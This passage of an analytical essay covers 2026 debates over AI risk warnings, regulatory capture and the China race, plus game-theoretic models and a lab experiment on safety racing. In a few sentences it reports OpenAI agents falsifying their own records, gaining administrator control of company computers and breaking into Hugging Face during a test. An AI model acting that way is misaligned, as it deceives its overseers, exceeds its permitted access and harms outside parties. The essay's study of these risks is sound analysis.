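Huang's second point, about track records, also has some merit. Hwang reports that Huang cited predictions that AI would soon replace radiologists and junior office workers, which had not come true. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that is weak by today's standards, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later after finding no strong evidence of any. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, was then OpenAI's policy director and helped explain the decision to the public.

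These failed or premature warnings were about jobs and misuse, however, so they are little evidence about loss of control. Nobody can judge a prediction of extinction by its record, because it will look wrong every year until it comes true. A fairer test is whether the smaller things pessimists expected to see first have happened. Researchers had argued for years that capable systems would evade oversight and acquire useful resources, whatever their goals. In July, OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records and gained administrator control of some of the company's computers. That behavior matched the pessimists' theory, though the theory could still be wrong about superintelligence.

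Huang's own prediction is no better grounded than the ones he attacks. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes him telling CBS that there is "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. That is a stronger claim than Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, since under the ordinary rules of probability no evidence can raise an estimate of exactly zero. But Huang was presumably speaking loosely, and he was talking about 2030 while Hubinger's estimate covered a decade, so the two disagree less than it seems.

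Huang seems to treat loss of control as an engineering problem. He accepts that safety concerns are legitimate. Hwang reports that Huang thinks labs run into trouble as they grow from research groups into large engineering organisations, and that they can fix it by finding the causes and monitoring more closely. Huang also thinks AI that helps to improve AI is an ordinary gain in productivity, because companies test each model before release. His account fits the faulty test at OpenAI quite well, but checks before release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

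### Whether the warnings do harm

Huang told Klein that alarm could scare young people out of going to college, because they would expect AI to take their jobs, but he gave no figures. Gavin Baker, an investor, complained on the All-In podcast in August that Amodei had turned the public against AI, increased opposition to data centres and put America's lead at risk. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the dispute that followed.

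Fear of a technology can do damage. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down about half its nuclear capacity and burned more coal instead. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the resulting air pollution killed about 1,100 more people a year. If AI can speed up medicine as much as the labs hope, delaying it will also lead to more deaths.

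Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-year slowdown delays treatments that would have saved 5 million people. The world has about 8 billion people, so the slowdown saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. People who put the risk at 10% will think that is easy to achieve, while those who put it at one in a million will think it impossible, because a slowdown can't remove more risk than there is. So the complaint that warnings do harm depends heavily on whether the warnings are true.

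Bessent made a narrower complaint in October. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying, "This alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that’s not leadership." This may be fair to some people, but not to Amodei, who had proposed mandatory testing in June and a three-step plan for slowing down in September. Bessent may think those are bad solutions, but that is a different criticism from saying that Amodei offered none.

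### How worried the public is, and why

Most Americans do want AI to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a survey published on 8 October by the AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, but fewer than half said so about competing with China.

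Other polls show similar results. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and published the result as *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. One of the five, a Quinnipiac poll from September, found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People can express concern without giving anything up, and they can call every item on a list very important, so these answers are better evidence of a general mood than of how much people would sacrifice for safety.

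Amodei denied in August that he or other AI leaders were the main cause of that mood. He called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven’t yet delivered on our big promises". This answer conveniently clears his warnings of blame, though he does accept blame for the undelivered promises.

An experiment by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) shows that warnings can raise worry. They gave 10,800 people news headlines about AI that described catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it, but all groups were still much more worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. We can't tell from a few headlines in a survey how much of the nation's worry comes from years of warnings.

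Pew Research Center has repeatedly polled Americans on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% by August 2023 and was 50% in 2025. Between the 2022 and 2023 polls, millions of people tried ChatGPT, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, so the timing of the rise fits both Amodei's explanation and Baker's. Worry then stayed level for two years while lab leaders kept warning, including Amodei's forecast in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. That fits Amodei's explanation somewhat better than Baker's.

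Many people also worry about AI for reasons that have little to do with extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job. He could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. It's hard to tell how much the labs contributed to that worry, since it could have come from the development of self-driving trucks.

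### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal outcome, because a regulated industry cares far more than the public does about the details of its rules.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Axios' *New AI battle* reported. He was replying to a new essay by Anthropic's Jack Clark, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which Clark argued that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. The quarrel between Sacks and Anthropic was largely about state laws. The White House had backed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which Anthropic called "too blunt".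 After the ban failed, Anthropic endorsed a major AI bill in California.

A common defence is that Clark means what he says, but sincerity doesn't answer Sacks. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", and Karpf, who also criticises Amodei's plans, agrees that he is sincere. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that both Baptists and bootleggers favoured banning the sale of alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists sincerely thought drinking was wrong, while the bootleggers made money from a day without legal competition. A lab could easily believe its own warnings and also profit from the regulation it supports.

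The fullest version of the charge is the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), by Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser in Washington. He thinks mandatory testing and complicated rules would suit Anthropic because it can afford the staff to comply with them, while a ten-person start-up could not. He also worries that if the law discouraged companies from publishing open-weight models, businesses would have to buy access from a company like Anthropic. He argues too that limits on chip exports led China to build its own chip industry, though this complaint has less to do with regulatory capture.

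Rules can favour large companies even when nobody intends them to. In 2018 the European Union began enforcing a strict privacy law that applied to big and small companies alike. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites then cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15%, and that the market for those suppliers became more concentrated, with Google gaining share.

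Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors". According to Kahn, he explained that many of the laws Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, while others apply only to the most advanced models. Anyone can check this by reading the laws. The California law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so those duties would not apply to Miller's ten-person start-up.

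The answer is weaker for mid-sized companies. Suppose testing costs every large developer $20 million a year. In August Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, so it would spend 0.03% of that on testing. A company with $600 million in revenue would spend more than 3%. That company is also more likely to threaten Anthropic than a ten-person start-up is. A threshold that protects the smallest developers can still make it harder for a mid-sized one to catch up. Governments could reduce the problem by paying for the tests or by charging each company according to its revenue.

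Open-weight developers can't withdraw a model once people have copied it, so a regulator would have good reason to be stricter with them. Amodei told his critics in August that he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models", but whether the rules do so will depend on where they set the limits. Sacks described the underlying disagreement well when he wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to hand out widely, whereas Sacks's side thinks it "too powerful to centralize". Centralization is a serious worry even if Anthropic's motives are pure, since a few companies and officials who control the strongest AI could abuse it.

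Sacks also predicted that a regulator would become a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues, and that models would wait for approval while China went ahead. The events of June partly support his prediction, because the government kept two of Anthropic's models out of use for weeks. But it did this through export control law, without such a regulator, and Anthropic had no fixed procedure for getting them back into use. Even a slow regulator might have been quicker if it had a published timetable.

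Decker writes that the government then imposed similar controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and he treats both cases as proof that Anthropic's scheme backfired. The government had switched off Anthropic's best product just after the company filed to sell shares. Anthropic may have attempted regulatory capture and failed, but the episode makes it harder to argue that frightening officials is a dependable way to make money.

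Huang offered a different explanation, telling CBS that the labs are "not asking for more laws" and want relief "of the laws we do have". He didn't name the laws, but competition law is the obvious candidate, because rivals who agree to limit what they produce normally break it. Amodei has acknowledged that some agreements to slow down would need the government's support for this reason. Huang is right that the public should be wary of an exemption that lets the leading companies coordinate in private. But at least one lab, Anthropic, does want new laws. The mandatory tests it proposed in June would let the government block the company's own models.

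### Losing the lead to China

In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). He could make this argument even if he thought AI was unsafe. If the strongest systems will determine which country is richest and best armed, a slowdown that only America observes could leave the world with an authoritarian superpower and no safer AI.

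The more China depends on copying American AI models, the less America loses by slowing down. Suppose America leads by eight months and its labs halve their speed. If China carries on at its old pace, it catches up in 16 months. But Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, reported that Bessent told Congress Chinese firms distil American models, which means training their own on the answers those models give. If half of China's progress comes from following American labs in this way, China slows to three-quarters of its old pace and needs 32 months to catch up. These numbers are invented, and the real share of progress that comes from copying could be much smaller.

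Most of the labs that want a slowdown also have a proposal for dealing with China. Amodei would keep chips from China and begin with an agreement among democracies. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Altman called for a compact between Washington and Beijing. Trump said in late September that he did not want an AI safety deal with China, according to Stan. If Washington rules out an agreement, the prediction that China won't slow down is more likely to come true, and nobody will find out whether China would have accepted one.

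Trump has gone further and suggested that the slowdown campaign itself may serve China. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), he told Huang that the pushback against AI was playing into the hands of people who didn't want it to happen, and said "It could also be China". He offered no evidence, and Chinese state media had described the same slowdown proposal as a plot to contain China.

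His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, takes loss of control more seriously. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed uncontrolled AI agents in September. Bessent wants the two governments to tell each other when something goes wrong. He described his goal as "safe acceleration". When Axios asked about executives who warn that they could lose control of their models, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down."

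One company could follow that advice without America losing its lead, because the other American labs would carry on. If they all followed it, the result would be the slowdown that Bessent says the country must avoid. His advice fits that view only if he expects just some labs to listen, and those would probably be the most careful ones.

Another problem with "nothing else would matter" is that winning the race helps America only if the winner can control what it has built. If nobody can, it makes little difference which country wins. The China argument therefore can't replace an estimate of how likely loss of control is, and it is strongest for people who think that risk is small.

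### What the critics stand to gain

Huang suspects that the labs have "ulterior reasons" for their warnings, though he added, "I don’t know what their motives are." He inferred a hidden motive because the claims made no sense to him. That inference works only if no one could sincerely believe the claims, but Turing and Wiener believed something similar and had no AI company to promote.

The same suspicion applies at least as strongly to Huang. The labs would buy fewer Nvidia chips in a slowdown, and the company's shares fell 3.4% on the day of Trump's call, as investors worried that spending might slow. Huang's position on China is also awkward, because he cites Chinese competition as a reason to keep going fast, yet he had lobbied for permission to sell advanced chips there. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its better chips in China in return for a quarter of the revenue.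 Huang argues, perhaps correctly, that Chinese developers who use American chips will stay dependent on American technology, but that dependence would also be very good for Nvidia.

Sacks and Baker are technology investors, and Axios asked whether it was hypocritical for Sacks to accuse others of capturing policy. Trump had an election in November and had praised data centres as a source of wealth. Bessent is responsible for an economy that depended heavily on AI spending. Decker and Miller have less obvious stakes.

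The critics may be right even if they stand to gain from what they say. The same is true of Amodei, whose company might gain from the rules he wants, and of anyone else who works in AI. A person's interest in a claim is a reason to check it against evidence they don't control, such as the text of a bill or an outside investigation. It is also a reason to take more notice when they say something against that interest. Huang praised Coxon's "great courage" and said that companies should pause or pace their work if they feel out of control. He risked little by saying this, but his remarks are hard to reconcile with calling the whole subject a hoax, as the president did while Huang held the phone.

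### Sceptics who take the risk seriously

A person can doubt the labs' predictions without thinking that AI is harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that AI resembles electricity or the internet more than a new species, and rejects both utopian and dystopian forecasts. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more scornful. Their essay *AI as Social Technology*, also published by the institute, traces today's arguments about AI to a dream from 1990s science fiction and calls it "a scandal" that the dream still shapes debate. The worry is older than the 1990s, and an idea that began in fiction can still be true, as submarines and space travel show.

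In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out the most useful version of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the slowness of people and organisations to change will limit the pace more than the technology does. An AI might design a drug in a day, but the clinical trials would still take years. They believe many AI chief executives ignore such bottlenecks, and that some of the industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake when they treat slowing AI down as the main way to keep people safe.

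They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. This evidence is relevant but will date quickly, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models. They also have a stake in these views, which they announced along with a new research organisation devoted to them.

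Kapoor and colleagues want society to rely on many defences, including alignment, and they consider resilience the most neglected. A resilient hospital, for instance, could keep treating patients after an AI disabled its computers. Bessent made a similar point in October, saying that the country needed to "start worrying more about resilience and defense, too". Better defences would help whether the danger came from a criminal, a Chinese model or an American lab's own agents, so people can support them without agreeing on the odds of extinction.

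The July attack is a partial exception to their argument about bottlenecks. Slow institutions delay AI when it needs a regulator's approval or a manager's cooperation, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without either. An AI that acts through computer networks can do harm much faster than a hospital or a government can adopt it. Slow institutions protect people from sudden change, but they may also delay the response to that harm.

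## Whether competition reduces safety effort: models and experiments

Coxon, Benton and other insiders believe that competition pushes labs to do less safety work. They can describe the pressure they felt, but they can't say whether any lab would respond to it the same way. Game theory can help predict what each competitor would do given what the others are doing, and experiments can test whether people behave as predicted.

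The worry is usually called a race to the bottom, in which competitors each cut safety effort because the others do or might. Amanda Askell and colleagues, quoted in Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), call it a "collective action problem," in which everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each thinks it does better by not cooperating.

### Racing to the precipice

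*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level then determines the risk of disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, the risk is 30%.

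A team gets 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, which also runs from 0 to 1. A team with no enmity therefore values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and that all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, where *μ* is the highest possible capability. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to the team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so teams take fewer precautions when there are more of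 them, when their enmity is greater, or when the range of possible capabilities is narrower. If *μ* is at least *en*, they take every precaution.

The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with a maximum capability of 2. At that setting, a very skilled team can beat a weak one while taking full safety precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows them all |
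|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, enmity between teams matters as much as the number of teams. Coxon thought that people at Anthropic were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China. In the model, such paranoia makes a disaster more likely even if nobody becomes less afraid of one.

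More surprisingly, teams can take greater risks when they know how capable the others are. The leader then chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to reduce safety that far. Frontier labs know a good deal about one another because they publish benchmark scores, but each also has unreleased models that its rivals can only guess at.

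Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, but only if skill counts for much more than cutting corners on safety. The weak teams are then the ones that cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

Nobody can measure a lab's enmity on a scale from 0 to 1, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that safety work only slows a lab down. If Pachocki is right that poor monitoring will increasingly hold back progress, some safety work will help a lab win, and the race will be less dangerous than the formulas imply.

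### Two labs and one prize

A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows how a race can change a lab's behavior without changing its goals. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100, which the winner collects only if its AI causes no disaster. A careful winner causes a disaster 2% of the time and a fast one 10% of the time. If both labs work the same way, each wins half the time, but a fast lab beats a careful one 80% of the time. If there is a disaster, both labs lose 100, whoever caused it.

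If both are careful, each has a 49% chance of winning without a disaster, which adds 49 to its expected payoff. Each also has a 2% chance of losing 100, which subtracts 2 and leaves 47. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 47 | 11.2 |
| Lab goes fast | 63.6 | 35 |

Each lab does better by going fast, whatever its rival does, so both go fast and get 35, although each would have got 47 if both had been careful. The risk of disaster rises from 2% to 10%. Both labs dislike disaster as much as before, and both would vote for a rule that made them be careful. Larkfield, the invented company that gave its safety team four weeks instead of ten, may have been in this position.

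The result depends on how much a disaster costs the lab:

- Below about 359, the lab goes fast whatever its rival does.
- Between about 359 and 1,588, it does best by copying its rival.
- Above about 1,588, it is careful whatever its rival does.

The second threshold is so high because being careful alone achieves little. When a lab chooses caution over speed against a fast rival, the total risk falls only from 10% to 8.4%, because the fast rival usually wins, whereas the same choice against a careful rival cuts the risk from 8.4% to 2%.

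Economists call the original version of this game a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, disputes that the label fits AI and lets readers try their own estimates of the chance of doom. The example shows why the estimates matter. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1,000, two careful labs get 29 each and two fast labs lose 55 each, and in both cases neither lab gains by changing its speed alone. Labs in that position need good reason to believe that the other lab will be careful too, but they don't need new motives and may not need penalties.

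An agreement could provide that reason if competition law allowed it. Felstead adds that labs may avoid working together even when their plans are legal, because they fear an investigation. He proposes clearer official guidance and legal protection for some kinds of safety cooperation.

### Why fear of disaster may not be enough

The highest threshold raises a puzzle about people who say that AI could kill everyone. If the prize is worth $100 billion, a disaster has to cost about $1.6 trillion before a lab will be careful against a fast rival. American government agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so a disaster that killed 160,000 people would meet that threshold. A lab that counted everyone's losses and believed there was a real chance of extinction should therefore be careful whatever its rivals did.

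One explanation is that labs count mainly their own losses. Another is that they overestimate how dangerous their rivals are. Suppose a lab believes that its rival would cause a disaster 20% of the time if it went fast, while the lab itself would do so only 10% of the time. The lab then expects a total risk of 16.4% if it is careful and 15% if it goes fast, because going fast makes it more likely to win. Going fast therefore looks safer, and a worse disaster only strengthens the case for it. If both labs believe this about each other and both are wrong, they run a 10% risk when they could have run a 2% risk by both being careful.

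*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a related problem the "Saviour's Trap". It can arise when players invest different amounts in safety and so run different risks of building misaligned AI. The paper's main model has only two players, who are equally good at learning to make AI safe, so it fits a contest between America and China better than one among five companies.

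*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more companies puts more into speed and raises the risk of doom. Once the market is large enough, companies race towards AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

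The two-lab example shows one way this could happen. When the loss from a disaster is 1,000, two labs that both rush each expect to lose 55. If one drops out and the other keeps rushing, the lab that dropped out expects to lose 100, because it would still suffer from a disaster but can no longer win the prize. If the remaining lab slows down once it has no competitor, the lab that dropped out expects to lose only 20. Whether a lab should drop out therefore depends on how its rival would respond, which is also what Irving and Alexander disagree about when they consider unilateral pauses.

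### How much a common rule might slow the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much longer labs would take if they stopped competing. The model follows three labs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Going slowly gives safety researchers more time to learn, but it also exposes people to each dangerous system for longer.

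In Gan's model, racing labs take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a single rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then adjusted the model so that racing labs would choose that speed. The fast race is therefore an assumption of the model rather than a prediction. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on accepting the scenario.

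In this model, labs rush partly because each bears only some of the risk its speed creates, and partly because arriving early improves its chance of winning the prize. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in risk to the contest for the prize. That share falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

The model also gives some support for limiting speed directly. If a rule made every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times what Gan assumes, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%. If one lab alone slowed to the ideal pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way, though the common belief is that they would not slow at all.

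On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI joined Nvidia in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord's audits could lower the risk by improving safety work but would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much as before by speeding up.

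A more surprising result is that labs would slow to the ideal pace if they published everything. If every lab shared each advance immediately, none could get ahead, so they would have no reason to rush. In practice, labs would keep some research secret, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

Openness has the opposite effect in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because teams learn how close their rivals are without being able to use what those rivals know. In a more recent model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, which Gan summarises, however, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. "Transparency" is therefore too vague a remedy for racing. A lab may hurry if it learns that it is one month behind, but it may find it easier to hold back if it can check that nobody is cheating on a slowdown.

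### A race between people

Few researchers have tested these ideas on people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports one of the most direct attempts. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

Players competed in pairs, each running an imaginary company. In every round, a player chose SAFE and moved forward one step, or chose UNSAFE and moved one and a half. UNSAFE also earned more in that round, 2.4 units instead of 1 against a SAFE rival and 2 units instead of 0.6 against an UNSAFE rival. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

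The winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen UNSAFE, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair's group.

Under these rules, two players who always chose SAFE for nine rounds would get 59 units each. Two who always chose UNSAFE could expect about 61 units each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. After the first round, players chose UNSAFE 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the others. Many people in the 60% and 90% groups therefore kept choosing UNSAFE, even though both players would have done far better by always choosing SAFE.

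Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting data. They expected players in the 90% group to be more careful than those in the 60% group, but found no difference. They also expected a player's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict how often the player chose UNSAFE, but it did not. They added the 10% group later, after revising their theory.

They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose UNSAFE were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This fits the middle range of the two-lab example, where each lab does best by copying the other. But players in a pair share a history, so both may choose UNSAFE without one causing the other to do so. In a different analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, the link was much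 weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is even weaker. Among players who had both just chosen SAFE, those who were behind were more likely to switch to UNSAFE, but the result was significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen UNSAFE against a SAFE rival, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those further ahead were more likely to choose UNSAFE again.

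The payment rule may also explain why players who were behind rushed. Only a winner could suffer a setback, and UNSAFE always paid more in the current round, so a player who expected to lose could choose it with almost no risk. Fear of falling behind would produce the same behaviour, and the experiment can't easily separate the two explanations. A trailing AI lab isn't protected in this way, since it would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else.

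The experiment also can't measure how much competition reduces caution, because it had no comparison group of people who faced the same choices without a rival. Han received funding for the work from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. But he and his colleague reported that their main predictions had failed, which makes the rest of their account easier to trust.

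Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who imitate whichever strategies earn most. When the maximum risk was 10%, always rushing did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to rush first and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start carefully and then copy the rival. If real competitors behave like this, the first move matters a lot, because two players who start carefully and then copy each other may stay careful for the whole race.

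A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), replaced the people in the same race with frontier language models and found that the models adopted more extreme policies than the people had. This could become important if labs let AI agents decide how to run their research. For now, the behavior of the people who approve tests and releases is a better guide to how labs act.

### When competition makes products safer

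Competition can also push companies to be more careful, because customers may leave a firm whose product harms them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider and the agencies can both pay for more safety training to make such accidents rarer.

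Competing agencies spend more on safety than they would if they aimed to maximise the whole industry's profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. It counts those sales as a gain, although part of that gain is a loss to the other agencies.

However, adding competitors can reduce how much each one spends on safety. Suppose that the agencies sell fairly similar holidays, that the provider does little safety training itself, and that doubling the safety data halves accidents. Under Tsoy's formulas, each of five agencies would spend about 53% more on safety than would be best for their joint profits. But each would spend about 17% less than it would with only two agencies, because the added competition shrinks its profits.

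In this model, the AI lab's customers compete with each other, and the lab has no rivals. The lab may spend too little on safety because its customers keep part of the benefit. A minimum safety standard increases safety spending in the model, but one that is too strict can make the lab leave the market.

Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risk. The mechanism probably would not work for it, because customers can't punish a lab by switching suppliers once people have permanently lost control of AI. The July intrusion was more serious than bad legal advice but less serious than a catastrophe. The publicity may still have cost OpenAI some business, even though Hugging Face was not a customer choosing a safer product.

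### What experts conclude

Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that companies which spend heavily on reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first, for instance by losing market share while they run more tests. They see the same trade-off in competition between countries, but don't claim to have measured the effect. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

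For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and change their answers. They rated 24 risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), each judging only the risks they knew about.

Competitive dynamics scored 3.49, tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the specialists gave competition a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. With practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risk, their estimate fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops in the survey. The specialists may think racing is easier to fix than other problems, though Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk with a high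 starting figure also has further to fall.

The survey's definition of catastrophe covers events that cause more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or equally serious damage to institutions. So 16.6% is not an estimate of the chance that racing leads to human extinction, or even to loss of control. People who study AI risk for a living may also worry about it more than other experts do. Many of them will have read papers such as *Racing to the Precipice*, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the theory is right. Han, who helped run the race experiment, is one of the survey's many co-authors.

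The same specialists put the chance of catastrophe from concentrated power at 18%, slightly above their figure for competition. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare in some circumstances. But a merger that eased the race would also bring the centralization that Sacks feared.

### From players to companies

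Players in a laboratory game know the odds and choose between options labelled SAFE and UNSAFE, whereas an AI lab has to work out which of its choices are dangerous, often from tests that its own models can recognise as tests. OpenAI's staff had no such labels when they resumed testing before the July intrusion.

A company also differs from a player in ways that could push its behaviour in either direction. It has safety staff who can object, and it may have to answer to courts, regulators and journalists. But it also has investors, and its employees may not feel individually responsible for what it does. Companies can talk to their rivals and sign contracts, which the players could not. The stakes are also larger, and a person who gambles with £2 may be more careful when a career is at stake, or less careful when a fortune in shares is. Because of these differences, and because different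 payments would have changed the result, the 56% of choices that were UNSAFE can't be used to estimate how often a real lab cuts corners.

Evidence from real industries avoids some of these problems, but it is mixed. In New York State, private garages run the emissions tests that cars must pass. Customers want a pass even when their cars pollute the air other people breathe. Victor Bennett and colleagues found in 2013 that garages with more competitors nearby were more lenient, apparently because drivers whose cars failed took their business elsewhere.

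After the United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978, competition increased, but the rate of fatal accidents kept falling. Passengers care about crashes, and the government continued to enforce safety rules. Still, the economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, particularly among smaller carriers, which suggests that financial pressure affected safety. Frontier labs resemble airlines when a failure would harm their own customers, but for loss of control they are more like the garages, because most of the harm would fall on other people and no regulator yet enforces a minimum standard across the industry.

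## What labs did when speed and caution conflicted

When a lab that claims to value both speed and caution has to give one up, its choice shows which it values more. The choice is better evidence if the lab had promised beforehand what it would do, if it lost something by choosing as it did, and if no other motive explains the choice equally well. The table applies these tests to eight decisions. In the first three, labs chose caution, and in the other five they chose speed, or at least freedom from outside control.

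| Decision | Earlier promise | Cost to the lab | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows its training, July–August 2026 | To safeguard dangerous models during development | Two weeks of some training, longer for other work | Its own agents had broken into its systems |
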